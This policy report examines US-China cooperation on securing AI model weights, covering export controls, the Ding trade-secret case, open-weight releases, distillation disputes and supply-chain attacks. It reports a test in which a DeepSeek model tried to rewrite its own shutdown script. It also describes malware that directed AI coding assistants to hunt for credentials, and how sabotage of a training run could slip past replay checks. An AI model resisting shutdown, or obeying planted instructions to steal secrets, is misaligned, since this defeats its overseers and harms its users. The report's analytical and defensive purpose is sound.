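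The critics have a stronger case when defenders need to attack a system to test it, because red teams build the kind of tool the rule controls. An unpublished AI system designed to write working exploits might also fall under the rule, since the controlled software includes programs for generating intrusion software. DARPA avoided this problem by having the AI Cyber Challenge finalists publish their systems. A team that wanted to test a similar system with Chinese partners without publishing it could need a license, even if both sides only wanted to repair software.

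Even when researchers don't need a license, they have to confirm this by checking how the rules classify the tool, whether the colleague's employer is on the Entity List, and whether the state owns a quarter of that employer. HSF Kramer warned that dealings with China would require this kind of additional checking. A large AI company can pay lawyers to do it, but a graduate student may give up on the collaboration instead. Nobody appears to have counted how many projects end this way.

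The rule can also push researchers toward a less safe choice, because they can avoid applying for a license by publishing the tool. Publication is usually the better outcome for a scanner, but publishing a tool that copies weights from unpatched servers would make it available to every criminal group, including many that could never have built it.

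## Have espionage prosecutions discouraged scientific exchange?

A researcher who has checked every export rule can still commit a crime by sharing something that belongs to an employer. Since 2018, US prosecutors have charged dozens of scientists and engineers over their ties to China. Some were accused of stealing trade secrets, and others of leaving a Chinese affiliation off a grant form. The cases frightened many researchers who had done nothing wrong, but it is harder to tell how much lawful research the prosecutions prevented.

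### Theft and economic espionage in US law

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* and the section that follows it define two crimes that can apply to taking one, economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. To convict someone of theft of trade secrets, prosecutors must prove that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. The maximum sentence for this crime is 10 years.

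Economic espionage carries a prison sentence of up to 15 years. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality". The Ninth Circuit's *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model instruction for juries in California and other western states, defines an instrumentality as any organization that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or manages. A Chinese public university or state-owned chip maker would probably qualify, while a private startup in Beijing usually would not.

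Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in 2025 that the benefit to the foreign government can be strategic or reputational as well as financial, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He added that the government need not have sponsored the theft, and that the thief need not have handed anything over. But the thief must intend or know that the theft will help China's government, not just China as a country.

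An engineer in California commits neither crime by sending a Beijing university a paper that her employer has approved. She risks both charges if she sends the unpublished design of her employer's alarm system without permission, because the university may count as an instrumentality of the Chinese government and knowing how the alarms work is a strategic benefit.

### What Linwei Ding copied

Chhabria was ruling in the case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen whom Google hired in 2019 to write software for its AI data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), in May 2022 he began copying text from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. Over the next year he took 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade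 secrets.

The documents described Google's own AI chips, its systems for connecting chips made by others, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The charges did not involve model weights. The documents could have helped a company build a data center for training AI, but nobody could have used them to run Google's Gemini.

In June 2022 a Beijing startup, Rongshu, offered Linwei Ding a job as chief technology officer. By the following May he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build the kind of software he worked on at Google. He didn't tell Google about either company. Zhisuan wrote in a company document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

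### How Google found out

Google nearly missed the theft. On December 2, 2023, Linwei Ding uploaded more files while he was in China, and this time the company noticed. A Google investigator questioned him by video six days later. According to The Wire China's account of the trial evidence, Ding denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Google did not yet know about the 14,000 pages when it did so.

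Three weeks later, someone tipped off Google that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Staff searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. They also saw on camera footage of the office entrance that a colleague had scanned his badge, at his request, on days when he was in China. He had already resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, 2024, and the FBI searched his home on January 6.

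He needed no hacking skill, because his job gave him access to the documents. Google was logging his file transfers, but for a year and a half nobody saw anything wrong with them. A limit on outgoing data would have done little to stop him. At 1 megabyte a second, the 14,000 pages could leave in less than four hours, even if each page took up a megabyte. A terabyte of weights would take 11.6 days at the same rate.

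The prosecution also made some of Google's defenses public. According to the indictment, Google compares the location of an employee's login with the last door the employee's badge opened, it restricts network access for staff visiting China, and copying text through the Notes app helped Linwei Ding avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors had a legal reason to include such details, since information counts as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. A developer that wants a thief prosecuted may therefore have to reveal some of its security measures to rival governments.

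### Why the judge overturned the espionage verdicts

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On August 20 Judge Chhabria acquitted him of all seven espionage counts but left the theft convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

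Linwei Ding finished his main uploads in spring 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn, when he met a state-owned company in Shanghai and signed an agreement with a university in Sichuan. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that Chhabria told prosecutors he could hardly infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October. Ding also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already seeking state customers, but prosecutors had not presented that download to the jury as a theft.

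Judge Chhabria found no indication that any of the engineer's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, according to the acquittal order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge wrote that by late 2023 the engineer had, at most, "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

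On September 1, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had lost nothing. They had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. He is appealing the theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

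In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and on MiraclePlus, the Beijing startup incubator that had invested in it, along with three entities tied to MiraclePlus. Americans may no longer invest in any of them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law behind the sanctions covers foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The law does not require proof of a link to a foreign government. Prosecutors had argued at trial that Linwei Ding deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google, and that he invented an email address for a Google vice president who would recommend him. A Chinese institution considering work with an engineer from an American laboratory now has reason to fear that the engineer may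 have taken trade secrets.

### Other thefts of AI and security secrets

In February 2026, prosecutors also charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing secrets from Google and other companies, including material on processor security and cryptography, and moving some of it to Iran. The charges were theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice, so prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone meant to help the Iranian government.

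That month a judge also sentenced Peter Williams, a former executive at the American defense contractor L3Harris, to more than seven years in prison for selling hacking tools to a Russian broker. The tools were meant for intelligence agencies and had nothing to do with AI, but the case shows what can happen when security research itself is secret. The government imposed sanctions on the broker, Operation Zero, the same day. Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* (2026) notes that this was the first use of the law the government later applied to MiraclePlus.

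Many disputes over AI secrets involve no foreign country. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying secrets about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI, but in February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of that complaint because it did not show any wrongdoing by OpenAI. These are civil cases over staff moving between American companies, and they would exist even if the United States and China were close allies. Counting them as evidence of Chinese espionage would exaggerate the threat, as would counting the recent prosecutions for smuggling AI chips, in which the defendants are accused of breaking export controls, not of stealing secrets.

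### The China Initiative

Much of the fear among scientists dates from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department started in November 2018 to fight trade-secret theft and hacking. Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review compiled a list of 77 cases for *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (2021), because the department had never published a full one. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted.

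A conviction rate of a quarter does not mean that juries acquitted the rest. Many cases were still open, and some defendants were hackers in China whom no American court was likely to try. The prosecutions of university scientists give a clearer picture. These mostly concerned whether a professor had disclosed Chinese jobs or funding to an American agency, and many of them collapsed:

| Scientist | University | Result |
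|---|---|---|
| Anming Hu | Tennessee | Acquitted in September 2021 after a mistrial |
| Gang Chen | MIT | Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2022 |
| Feng Tao | Kansas | Convicted on four counts, but courts had overturned all of them by July 2024 |
| Charles Lieber | Harvard | Convicted in December 2021 of lying about his Chinese ties and of tax offenses |

The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who led its national security division, said he had found no cases in which prosecutors acted out of prejudice. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias.

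### What the studies measured

*Caught in the crossfire* (2023), a paper in PNAS by Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, a period that included the last months of the China Initiative. Seventy-two percent of respondents did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent felt pressure to leave the country.

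These numbers are high, even considering that worried people were probably more likely to answer. However, the survey had no comparison group, and the rise in hostility toward Asian Americans during the pandemic could also have made people feel unsafe. The survey also measured only how scientists felt, so it doesn't show which projects they gave up.

Xie and colleagues also tracked scientists' moves using the addresses in their published papers. Nearly 20,000 researchers of Chinese descent who had begun their careers in the United States left between 2010 and 2021, and departures rose by 75 percent after the initiative began. Some would have left anyway, because Chinese universities were offering better salaries and laboratories, and the pandemic separated many people from their families.

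Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues used a stronger design in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024). They compared American life scientists who had collaborators in China with similar scientists who had collaborators in other countries, more than 113,000 people in all. After the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating scientists with undisclosed foreign ties in 2018, the productivity of the group with collaborators in China fell relative to the other group. Both groups lived through the pandemic in the United States, so the comparison removes much of the pandemic's effect, but not all of it, because China kept its borders closed longer than most countries.

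Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, in *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), estimated that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American PhD program between 2016 and 2019. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. The decline began before the best-known prosecutions, too early for the China Initiative to explain all of it, and the researchers attribute it to wider tensions between the two countries.

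The figures for AI are less bleak. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2023* found that American and Chinese researchers wrote about four times as many AI papers together in 2021 as in 2010, and more than researchers from any other pair of countries. But the number grew only 2.1 percent in the last year, the slowest growth in the period. The Carnegie Endowment's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) traced 100 leading researchers from China who were at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still at American institutions six years later. These were established researchers with good jobs, so their choices reveal little about students who decided not to come.

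### Does the fear reach AI security research?

None of these studies looked separately at researchers who work on weight security or cyber defense. The NIH results come from medicine and biology, and the PNAS survey left out company engineers, who do most of the weight protection. A count of co-authored AI papers could also miss a change in this field, because few researchers from rival states would have written together about protecting weights even when relations were better.

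Security researchers have reason to be more cautious. A biologist can usually publish everything in a project, while an engineer who protects weights knows many details that her employer wants to keep secret. If she is discussing a published method with a Chinese colleague and starts explaining how her company uses it, she may disclose a trade secret without meaning to. She would not be guilty of theft unless she had the required intent, but she could lose her job and spend years under investigation before a court cleared her. Gang Chen was under indictment for a year before prosecutors dropped his case.

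Supporters of prosecution answer that the threat from insiders is real and that China's government encouraged it. The Washington think tank ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) calls economic espionage a significant aspect of the Thousand Talents Program, which China started in 2008 to attract scientists from abroad. It cites Xiaoqing Zheng, a General Electric engineer. A jury convicted him of conspiring to steal turbine secrets to benefit China, and the Second Circuit (2024) upheld the verdict. The Linwei Ding case also supports this position, because Ding took secrets for his own profit, lied about it and was within days of leaving the country.

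Critics have stronger evidence that prosecutions over grant forms discouraged scientific exchange than that prosecutions for theft did. Honest researchers have little reason to worry when a man is prosecuted for copying 14,000 pages. They have good reason to worry when professors are prosecuted under unclear disclosure rules, because they cannot be sure that they filled in every form correctly. The government can punish insiders who steal without returning to those disclosure cases, and it kept its theft convictions against Linwei Ding after losing the espionage counts. The House of Representatives nevertheless passed a bill in September 2024 to create a program similar to the China Initiative, though it did not become law. A laboratory can protect its staff by approving in writing what they may discuss with a Chinese colleague.

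### China's limits on its own researchers

Chinese researchers have at least as much to fear from their own government. A revised Counter-Espionage Law, which took effect in July 2023, extended the definition of spying beyond state secrets to other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests", without defining those interests. It also covers cyberattacks on government bodies and critical infrastructure, and lets the authorities stop citizens who might endanger national security abroad from leaving the country. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that ordinary business records and academic research could fall under the new definition.

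Almost anything useful that an AI security researcher in Beijing could share might count as related to national security. A description of how a Chinese company detects intruders obviously would. Even an academic who works only with public data would have trouble proving that a foreign colleague's question about network defenses was innocent, and the maximum penalty for espionage in China is death.

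Chinese authorities have also told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025. Officials feared that travelers might reveal China's progress or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and, afterward, what they had done and whom they had met. In 2024, the founder of one major AI startup canceled a trip to the United States on Beijing's instructions.

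Nobody appears to have measured how much exchange these rules prevent. The number of American students in China fell from more than 11,000 in the 2018–19 academic year to fewer than 1,000 five years later, but the pandemic caused most of that drop. The reporting requirement probably matters more for security research than the canceled trips do, because even a sincere visitor has to tell officials at home about any defense an American explains.

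## Do China's open-weight releases change who has something to lose?

DeepSeek publishes its model weights for anyone to download, so it might have little use for American research on guarding them. Several leading Chinese developers have released the weights of their best models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs closed. The United States therefore has more to lose from weight theft than China does, and more to gain from research on preventing it.

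### Why an open-weight developer has little to trade

A thief would gain nothing by breaking into DeepSeek for weights that anyone can download from Hugging Face, so DeepSeek has no reason to pay for bandwidth limits or two-person approval to prevent their theft.

A Chinese company that publishes its models would also have little to offer in return for American research on weight security, since it gets less practice at keeping models secret. American officials might wonder why it wanted the research. The company could truthfully answer that it planned to keep its next model closed, but an intelligence service trying to study American defenses would give the same answer.

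Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that publishing weights also puts Chinese technology into products around the world and helps startups attract investors and staff. Chinese developers are short of chips, so they struggle to serve many users while training the next model. Open weights ease this problem because customers can run the model on their own computers.

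### Which Chinese models anyone can download

In early December 2026 most of the best-known Chinese models were open:

| Developer | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 | Open |
| Z.ai | GLM 5.2 | Open |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open |
| Alibaba | Strongest version of Qwen 3.6 | Closed |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8-Max | Open |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

Alibaba has changed course twice this year. It offered its strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its own servers, then published the weights of Qwen 3.8-Max. In mid-November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Webster thinks Alibaba withheld the Qwen 3.6 weights for business reasons. The company runs a huge cloud service, so it can serve more users itself than a startup can, and it can sell them other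 products.

According to Webster, people in Silicon Valley generally put the leading open Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones. If that is right, a criminal who steals the best American weights gets roughly what he could download for free half a year later, so the theft is worth less to someone willing to wait than the training cost suggests. But half a year matters a lot when defenders are using it to patch thousands of flaws, as they were after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview.

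### What an open-weight developer can still lose

Every open model is secret until its release. A thief who steals the weights two months before then has them two months before everyone else, and may get a version that the developer has not yet trained to refuse any requests. If the developer never publishes the weights, the thief's advantage lasts as long as the model stays competitive. Alibaba now faces this risk with Qwen4-Max, whose weights it has not published.

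Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also note that many "open" releases omit the training data and full code, so users cannot rebuild the model from scratch. A rival could still learn a lot by stealing the unreleased data and code from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

Companies that run their models for the public also have to protect their users' data. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' conversations and secret keys. Wiz told DeepSeek, which closed off public access to the database. An American company helped a Chinese one with an ordinary security failure, and neither had to explain how it protects its own systems.

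The Chinese government seems to think its companies have something worth stealing. In July officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai and discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

### Sabotage of a model in training

Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people trying to make SL5, the top security level on RAND's scale, available to American laboratories. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) asked why security would still matter if China caught up and kept publishing most of its models. She answered that a rival might sabotage a developer by corrupting the training data or damaging the model itself. If the damage was subtle, the developer could waste months of computing before noticing.

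Thiergart expects the temptation to sabotage rivals to grow as AI does more of the research on AI, because progress will then compound faster. If sabotage stops a laboratory's work for two months and research output doubles every year, a rival ends up with about 12 percent more output. If output doubles every month, the rival ends up with four times as much, and the victim may never catch up. Thiergart presents this as a scenario and cites no case of a state sabotaging AI training.

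In 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance said it had fired an intern for maliciously interfering with its model training, and it later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). ByteDance would have needed protection against this kind of insider sabotage even if it had published all its models.

Open-weight and closed developers have the same interest in keeping training intact, but each country would suspect the other of sabotage. They could still share some defenses. For example, a laboratory can repeat randomly chosen training steps on separate machines and compare the results. If it repeats 5 percent of the steps, a saboteur who tampers with 100 steps has only a 0.6 percent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of escaping every check. The laboratory can publish this method as long as it keeps secret whether a step will be checked until that step is finished. The check is weaker in practice because AI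 chips do not always produce the same numbers, and a careful saboteur could hide changes within those differences. It would also miss poisoned data that both sets of machines used.

### Is Beijing closing the door?

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as a promise that China would keep publishing its models. Webster points out that Xi then turned to risk and asked for "security and controllability". In Webster's reading, the government wants both and hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

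Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to stop open releases, because the state already watches its internet closely. He finds it more plausible that officials would act if an open model made cyberattacks on China much easier. They may also expect some warning, since American laboratories are ahead and would probably encounter the danger first.

Three months after the speech, the government proposed a way to control releases. On October 16, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. Xie and Huang (2026), reporting for the state news agency Xinhua, describe a planned ban on exporting technology that uses AI to write and mutate malicious code. Technology that uses AI to search for software vulnerabilities would need an export license. Models with at least 2 trillion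 parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) could also need one, according to Chan (2026) in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size.

The draft makes generous exceptions, however. Technology that is already public falls outside it. The controls would also not cover access through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company that wants to publish a restricted technology would get an automatic license, and Xie and Huang report that the same treatment would apply to joint research using foreign resources and to work on international standards. If the final rules keep these exceptions, a Chinese company could get permission for some joint security research more easily than its engineers' fear of the espionage law would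 suggest.

Even an automatic license gives the government a chance to refuse later. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register each transfer, naming the recipient, the country, the technology and its intended use. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on October 22 a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered for open release and overseas licensing. Beijing is creating the means to block releases, but so far they have continued. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4.

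### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On December 3, DeepSeek set its own limits on releasing model weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the company will compare each new model with the best existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

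DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed scores. To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose the best open model scores 60 on hacking and the best closed model scores 80.

| New model's score | Tier | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | L1 | Its standard safety assessment |
| 70 | L2 | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
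| 85 | L3 | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

L1 is based on the idea that one more weak model adds little danger when a stronger one is already available. But the limits move whenever anyone publishes a better model. If a competitor released an open model that scored 75, DeepSeek's 70-point model would drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. Özcan and colleagues had warned that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. Under DeepSeek's system, the less careful company's release would also loosen DeepSeek's rules.

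DeepSeek will test candidate models without the filters that run on its servers, since people who download the models don't get those filters. In a recent test by the Beijing organization Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of trials without the provider's filters and 12 percent with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

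DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members from management, security, legal, product and other teams, according to Liu (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The committee can invite outside experts, but DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full safety analyses, so outsiders may have to rely on the company's own judgment that a model has an adequate margin.

If DeepSeek ever withholds a model under these rules, it will have dangerous weights to guard, and withholding them will do little good if a criminal group can break in and copy them. DeepSeek would then want the weight security research it can do without today. Alibaba may need that research already, because its larger Qwen4-Max was still closed, although TechNode lists a December 4 release for the small Qwen4-35B-A3B.

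### Taking the danger out before release

Moonshot tried to make the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro safer to release by removing cyberattack material from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), but the lower score was still far above the previous model's 33 percent.

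Unlike this protection, a trained refusal leaves the skill in the model for anyone who removes the refusal. If the model never learned the skill, an attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it. Moonshot's figures do not show how much work that would take.

Removing the attack material had a modest effect. The new model gained 48 points over its predecessor and would have gained 57.5 without the removal, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. A model can apparently learn a good deal about hacking from ordinary programming, which fits Anthropic's explanation of where Mythos got its abilities. Removing attack material may also make a model worse at investigating attacks, which is what Hugging Face needed GLM 5.2 to do.

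The method would still be a good subject for joint research. Moonshot could tell Anthropic which kinds of material it removed and how it measured the effect without describing its servers. An attacker who read the results would learn what to put back, but such material already circulates among security researchers. The removal evidently didn't ruin Kimi K3.1 Pro for other work, since by December 3 it led all open-weight models on an index kept by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

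### The quarrel over distillation

American companies complain that Chinese developers take abilities from American models by distillation (training on the models' answers) and then give them away. Just Security traces the complaint to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek pulling large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and others of distilling their models on a wide scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, CTV News reported.

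In a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and alleged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). eSecurity Planet adds that the companies allegedly obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. At an illustrative price of $25 per million tokens, 10 billion tokens would cost $250,000, which is very little compared with the cost of training a leading model.

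The agencies accepted distillation as a legitimate technique but objected to how the companies allegedly got access, by misusing accounts, hiding behind proxy servers and evading the providers' controls. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) also mentions premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared by teams of developers.

China's government rejected all the accusations the next day. The foreign ministry called them unfounded, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies. The state-run Global Times carried the fullest reply, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Chen and Li relay the commerce ministry's argument that developers everywhere, including American ones, distill models, and that calling it an attack is a double standard.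 They also write that the US advisory contained no evidence.

The charge of a double standard is weak where the Chinese model is open. DeepSeek explicitly allowed others to distill its R1 model when it published the weights in 2025, while the American providers forbid this in their terms. The complaint about evidence is harder to dismiss, because the agencies made a serious accusation against six named companies without showing how they knew.

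### Why the accusers cannot show their evidence

Suppose Anthropic links 1,000 accounts to one Chinese developer because they all paid through the same reseller and asked similar questions in the same order. If Anthropic shows the developer this evidence, the developer can deny everything, then use several resellers and shuffle the questions next time. But an innocent company couldn't clear itself without seeing the records, and Anthropic would be reluctant to hand them over because they might also expose other customers.

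A provider cannot block everyone who looks suspicious, because a university that runs thousands of test questions through a model can look much like a company copying it. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Providers keep secret where they strike that balance, because knowing it would help a copier stay just within the limits.

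Open weights could make some evidence easier to share. An American provider could give suspicious accounts a few harmless but distinctive false answers, such as the birthplace of an invented poet, and wait for a rival to publish a model that repeats them. Anyone could then download the model and check, and the provider would not have to reveal how it identified the accounts. It would have to record the false answers beforehand with someone both sides trusted, or the rival would say the provider had made them up afterward. Each trap would work only once, and a developer that expected traps could filter its data.

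Official contact continued despite the quarrel. An analyst had warned in July that sanctions could wreck a planned dialogue on AI, but AsiaOne reports that in September the two governments set up both the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Joint research on detecting distillation is still unlikely, since Chinese developers would be helping to detect their own use of it.

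### Could cooperation start with open-weight standards?

In June 2026, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper proposed in The Wire China that the two countries begin with standards for open-weight models. They argue that both governments value such models and worry about misuse. Researchers anywhere can download the weights and check whether a model meets the standard, so neither country has to trust the other's inspectors. Loke and Casper would start with a regular technical working group and leave shared standards and red lines for later.

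At the conference in Shanghai, Yoshua Bengio suggested evaluating models, sharing those that are not too dangerous, and keeping back the rest. DeepSeek's policy already contains a version of this rule. The two countries could compare their tests without revealing anything about their networks, which makes testing a much easier subject than weight security.

Loke and Casper concede that governments may be tempted to use safety standards as a weapon, and a small change in a limit could be enough. On the hacking test that Moonshot used, a limit of 80 percent would have blocked Kimi K3.1 Pro, while a limit of 82 percent would have let it through. Negotiators would know whose model was at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied Washington against cheaper Chinese models, according to CTV News. A Chinese negotiator could also quote the White House adviser David Sacks, who accused leading American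 laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

China could use the same tactic by proposing rules that burden closed models, such as a requirement that outsiders inspect the weights. It would be harder to rig the rules if both sides agreed on the tests and limits before either knew how its next models would score. Applying the limits to American open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4, would also help.

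Even a fair test would restrict China more, because its developers publish many of their best models and the American leaders do not. A rule that restricts only publication would leave Anthropic and OpenAI free to sell access to models that Moonshot could not release. In return, American laboratories could promise to guard their closed models well enough to keep criminals from stealing them, since an attack on a hospital does the same harm whether the attacker downloaded the model or stole it. But researchers in Beijing, who can check a published model themselves, would have no comparable way to check how well Anthropic guards a closed one.

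## How do rivals already secure the open-source software they share?

A company that trains an AI model writes only a small part of the code it uses. The rest comes from its software supply chain, the outside code, packages, models and data that its software depends on. Much of that code is open source, so anyone can read, use and change it. Laboratories in Beijing and California use many of the same open-source programs, and when someone fixes one of them, both get the fix.

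### The same code in both countries

Many developers train their models with PyTorch, a free framework that began at Meta and now belongs to the nonprofit PyTorch Foundation. Three Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group and the chip maker Cambricon, joined the foundation in September 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). The Stack reports that Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon each got a seat on the governing board, as Huawei had earlier. More than 250 organizations in China contribute to the foundation's projects, according to Futurum Group's *PyTorch Foundation Deepens Chinese AI Ecosystem Ties*.

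Huawei and Cambricon are both on the US Entity List, but American engineers can still work on PyTorch with the two companies' engineers because the code is public.

Rivals that report and repair flaws in the open-source software they share are in effect cooperating, though no agreement obliges them to. The users of a package do not have to trust one another, and they do not privately exchange information such as logs of attacks on their own networks.

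Public warnings can still come quickly. On September 23, 2026, attackers put password-stealing malware into MemOS, a memory system for AI agents from the Shanghai company MemTensor. The malicious releases came out between 2:23 and 5:55 a.m. UTC, according to Lin (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media. Less than seven hours after the first release, the American security company Socket published a warning, Zanki's *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The malware contained code for spreading itself to other packages, but Lin reports that nobody had yet seen it spread.

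In January 2025, Positive Technologies, a Russian security company under US sanctions, found two malicious packages posing as DeepSeek software on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public library of Python code. It reported them to the American nonprofit that runs PyPI, which removed them.

### How attackers corrupted trusted packages

When a developer installs a package, the installer also fetches the packages it depends on. In December 2022, the "nightly" test version of PyTorch depended on torchtriton, a package PyTorch kept on its own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and the installer chose that copy by default. According to PyTorch (2022), the malware sent out the user's login keys and up to 1,000 files from the home folder. Anyone who installed the nightly version on Linux between December 25 and 30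 was at risk, but the stable version was safe. PyTorch published a warning the day after it learned of the attack, then renamed the package and reserved the new name on PyPI.

The backdoor in XZ Utils took more than two years to prepare. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and one volunteer had maintained it for years. From 2021 a contributor calling himself Jia Tan sent in useful improvements, while other accounts pressed the volunteer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a hidden way into servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on March 29, before the backdoor had reached most of the stable versions of Linux that companies run.

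In 2025 thieves also began to use AI tools in these attacks. That August they put malware into Nx, a popular tool for building software, and the malware instructed AI coding assistants on the victims' machines to search for passwords and keys. The attacks in 2026 hit AI software from three countries:

| Date in 2026 | Software | Developer's country | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 24 | LiteLLM | United States | Malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads |
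| May 11 | Mistral's Python package | France | One malicious version, in a campaign that hit over 170 packages |
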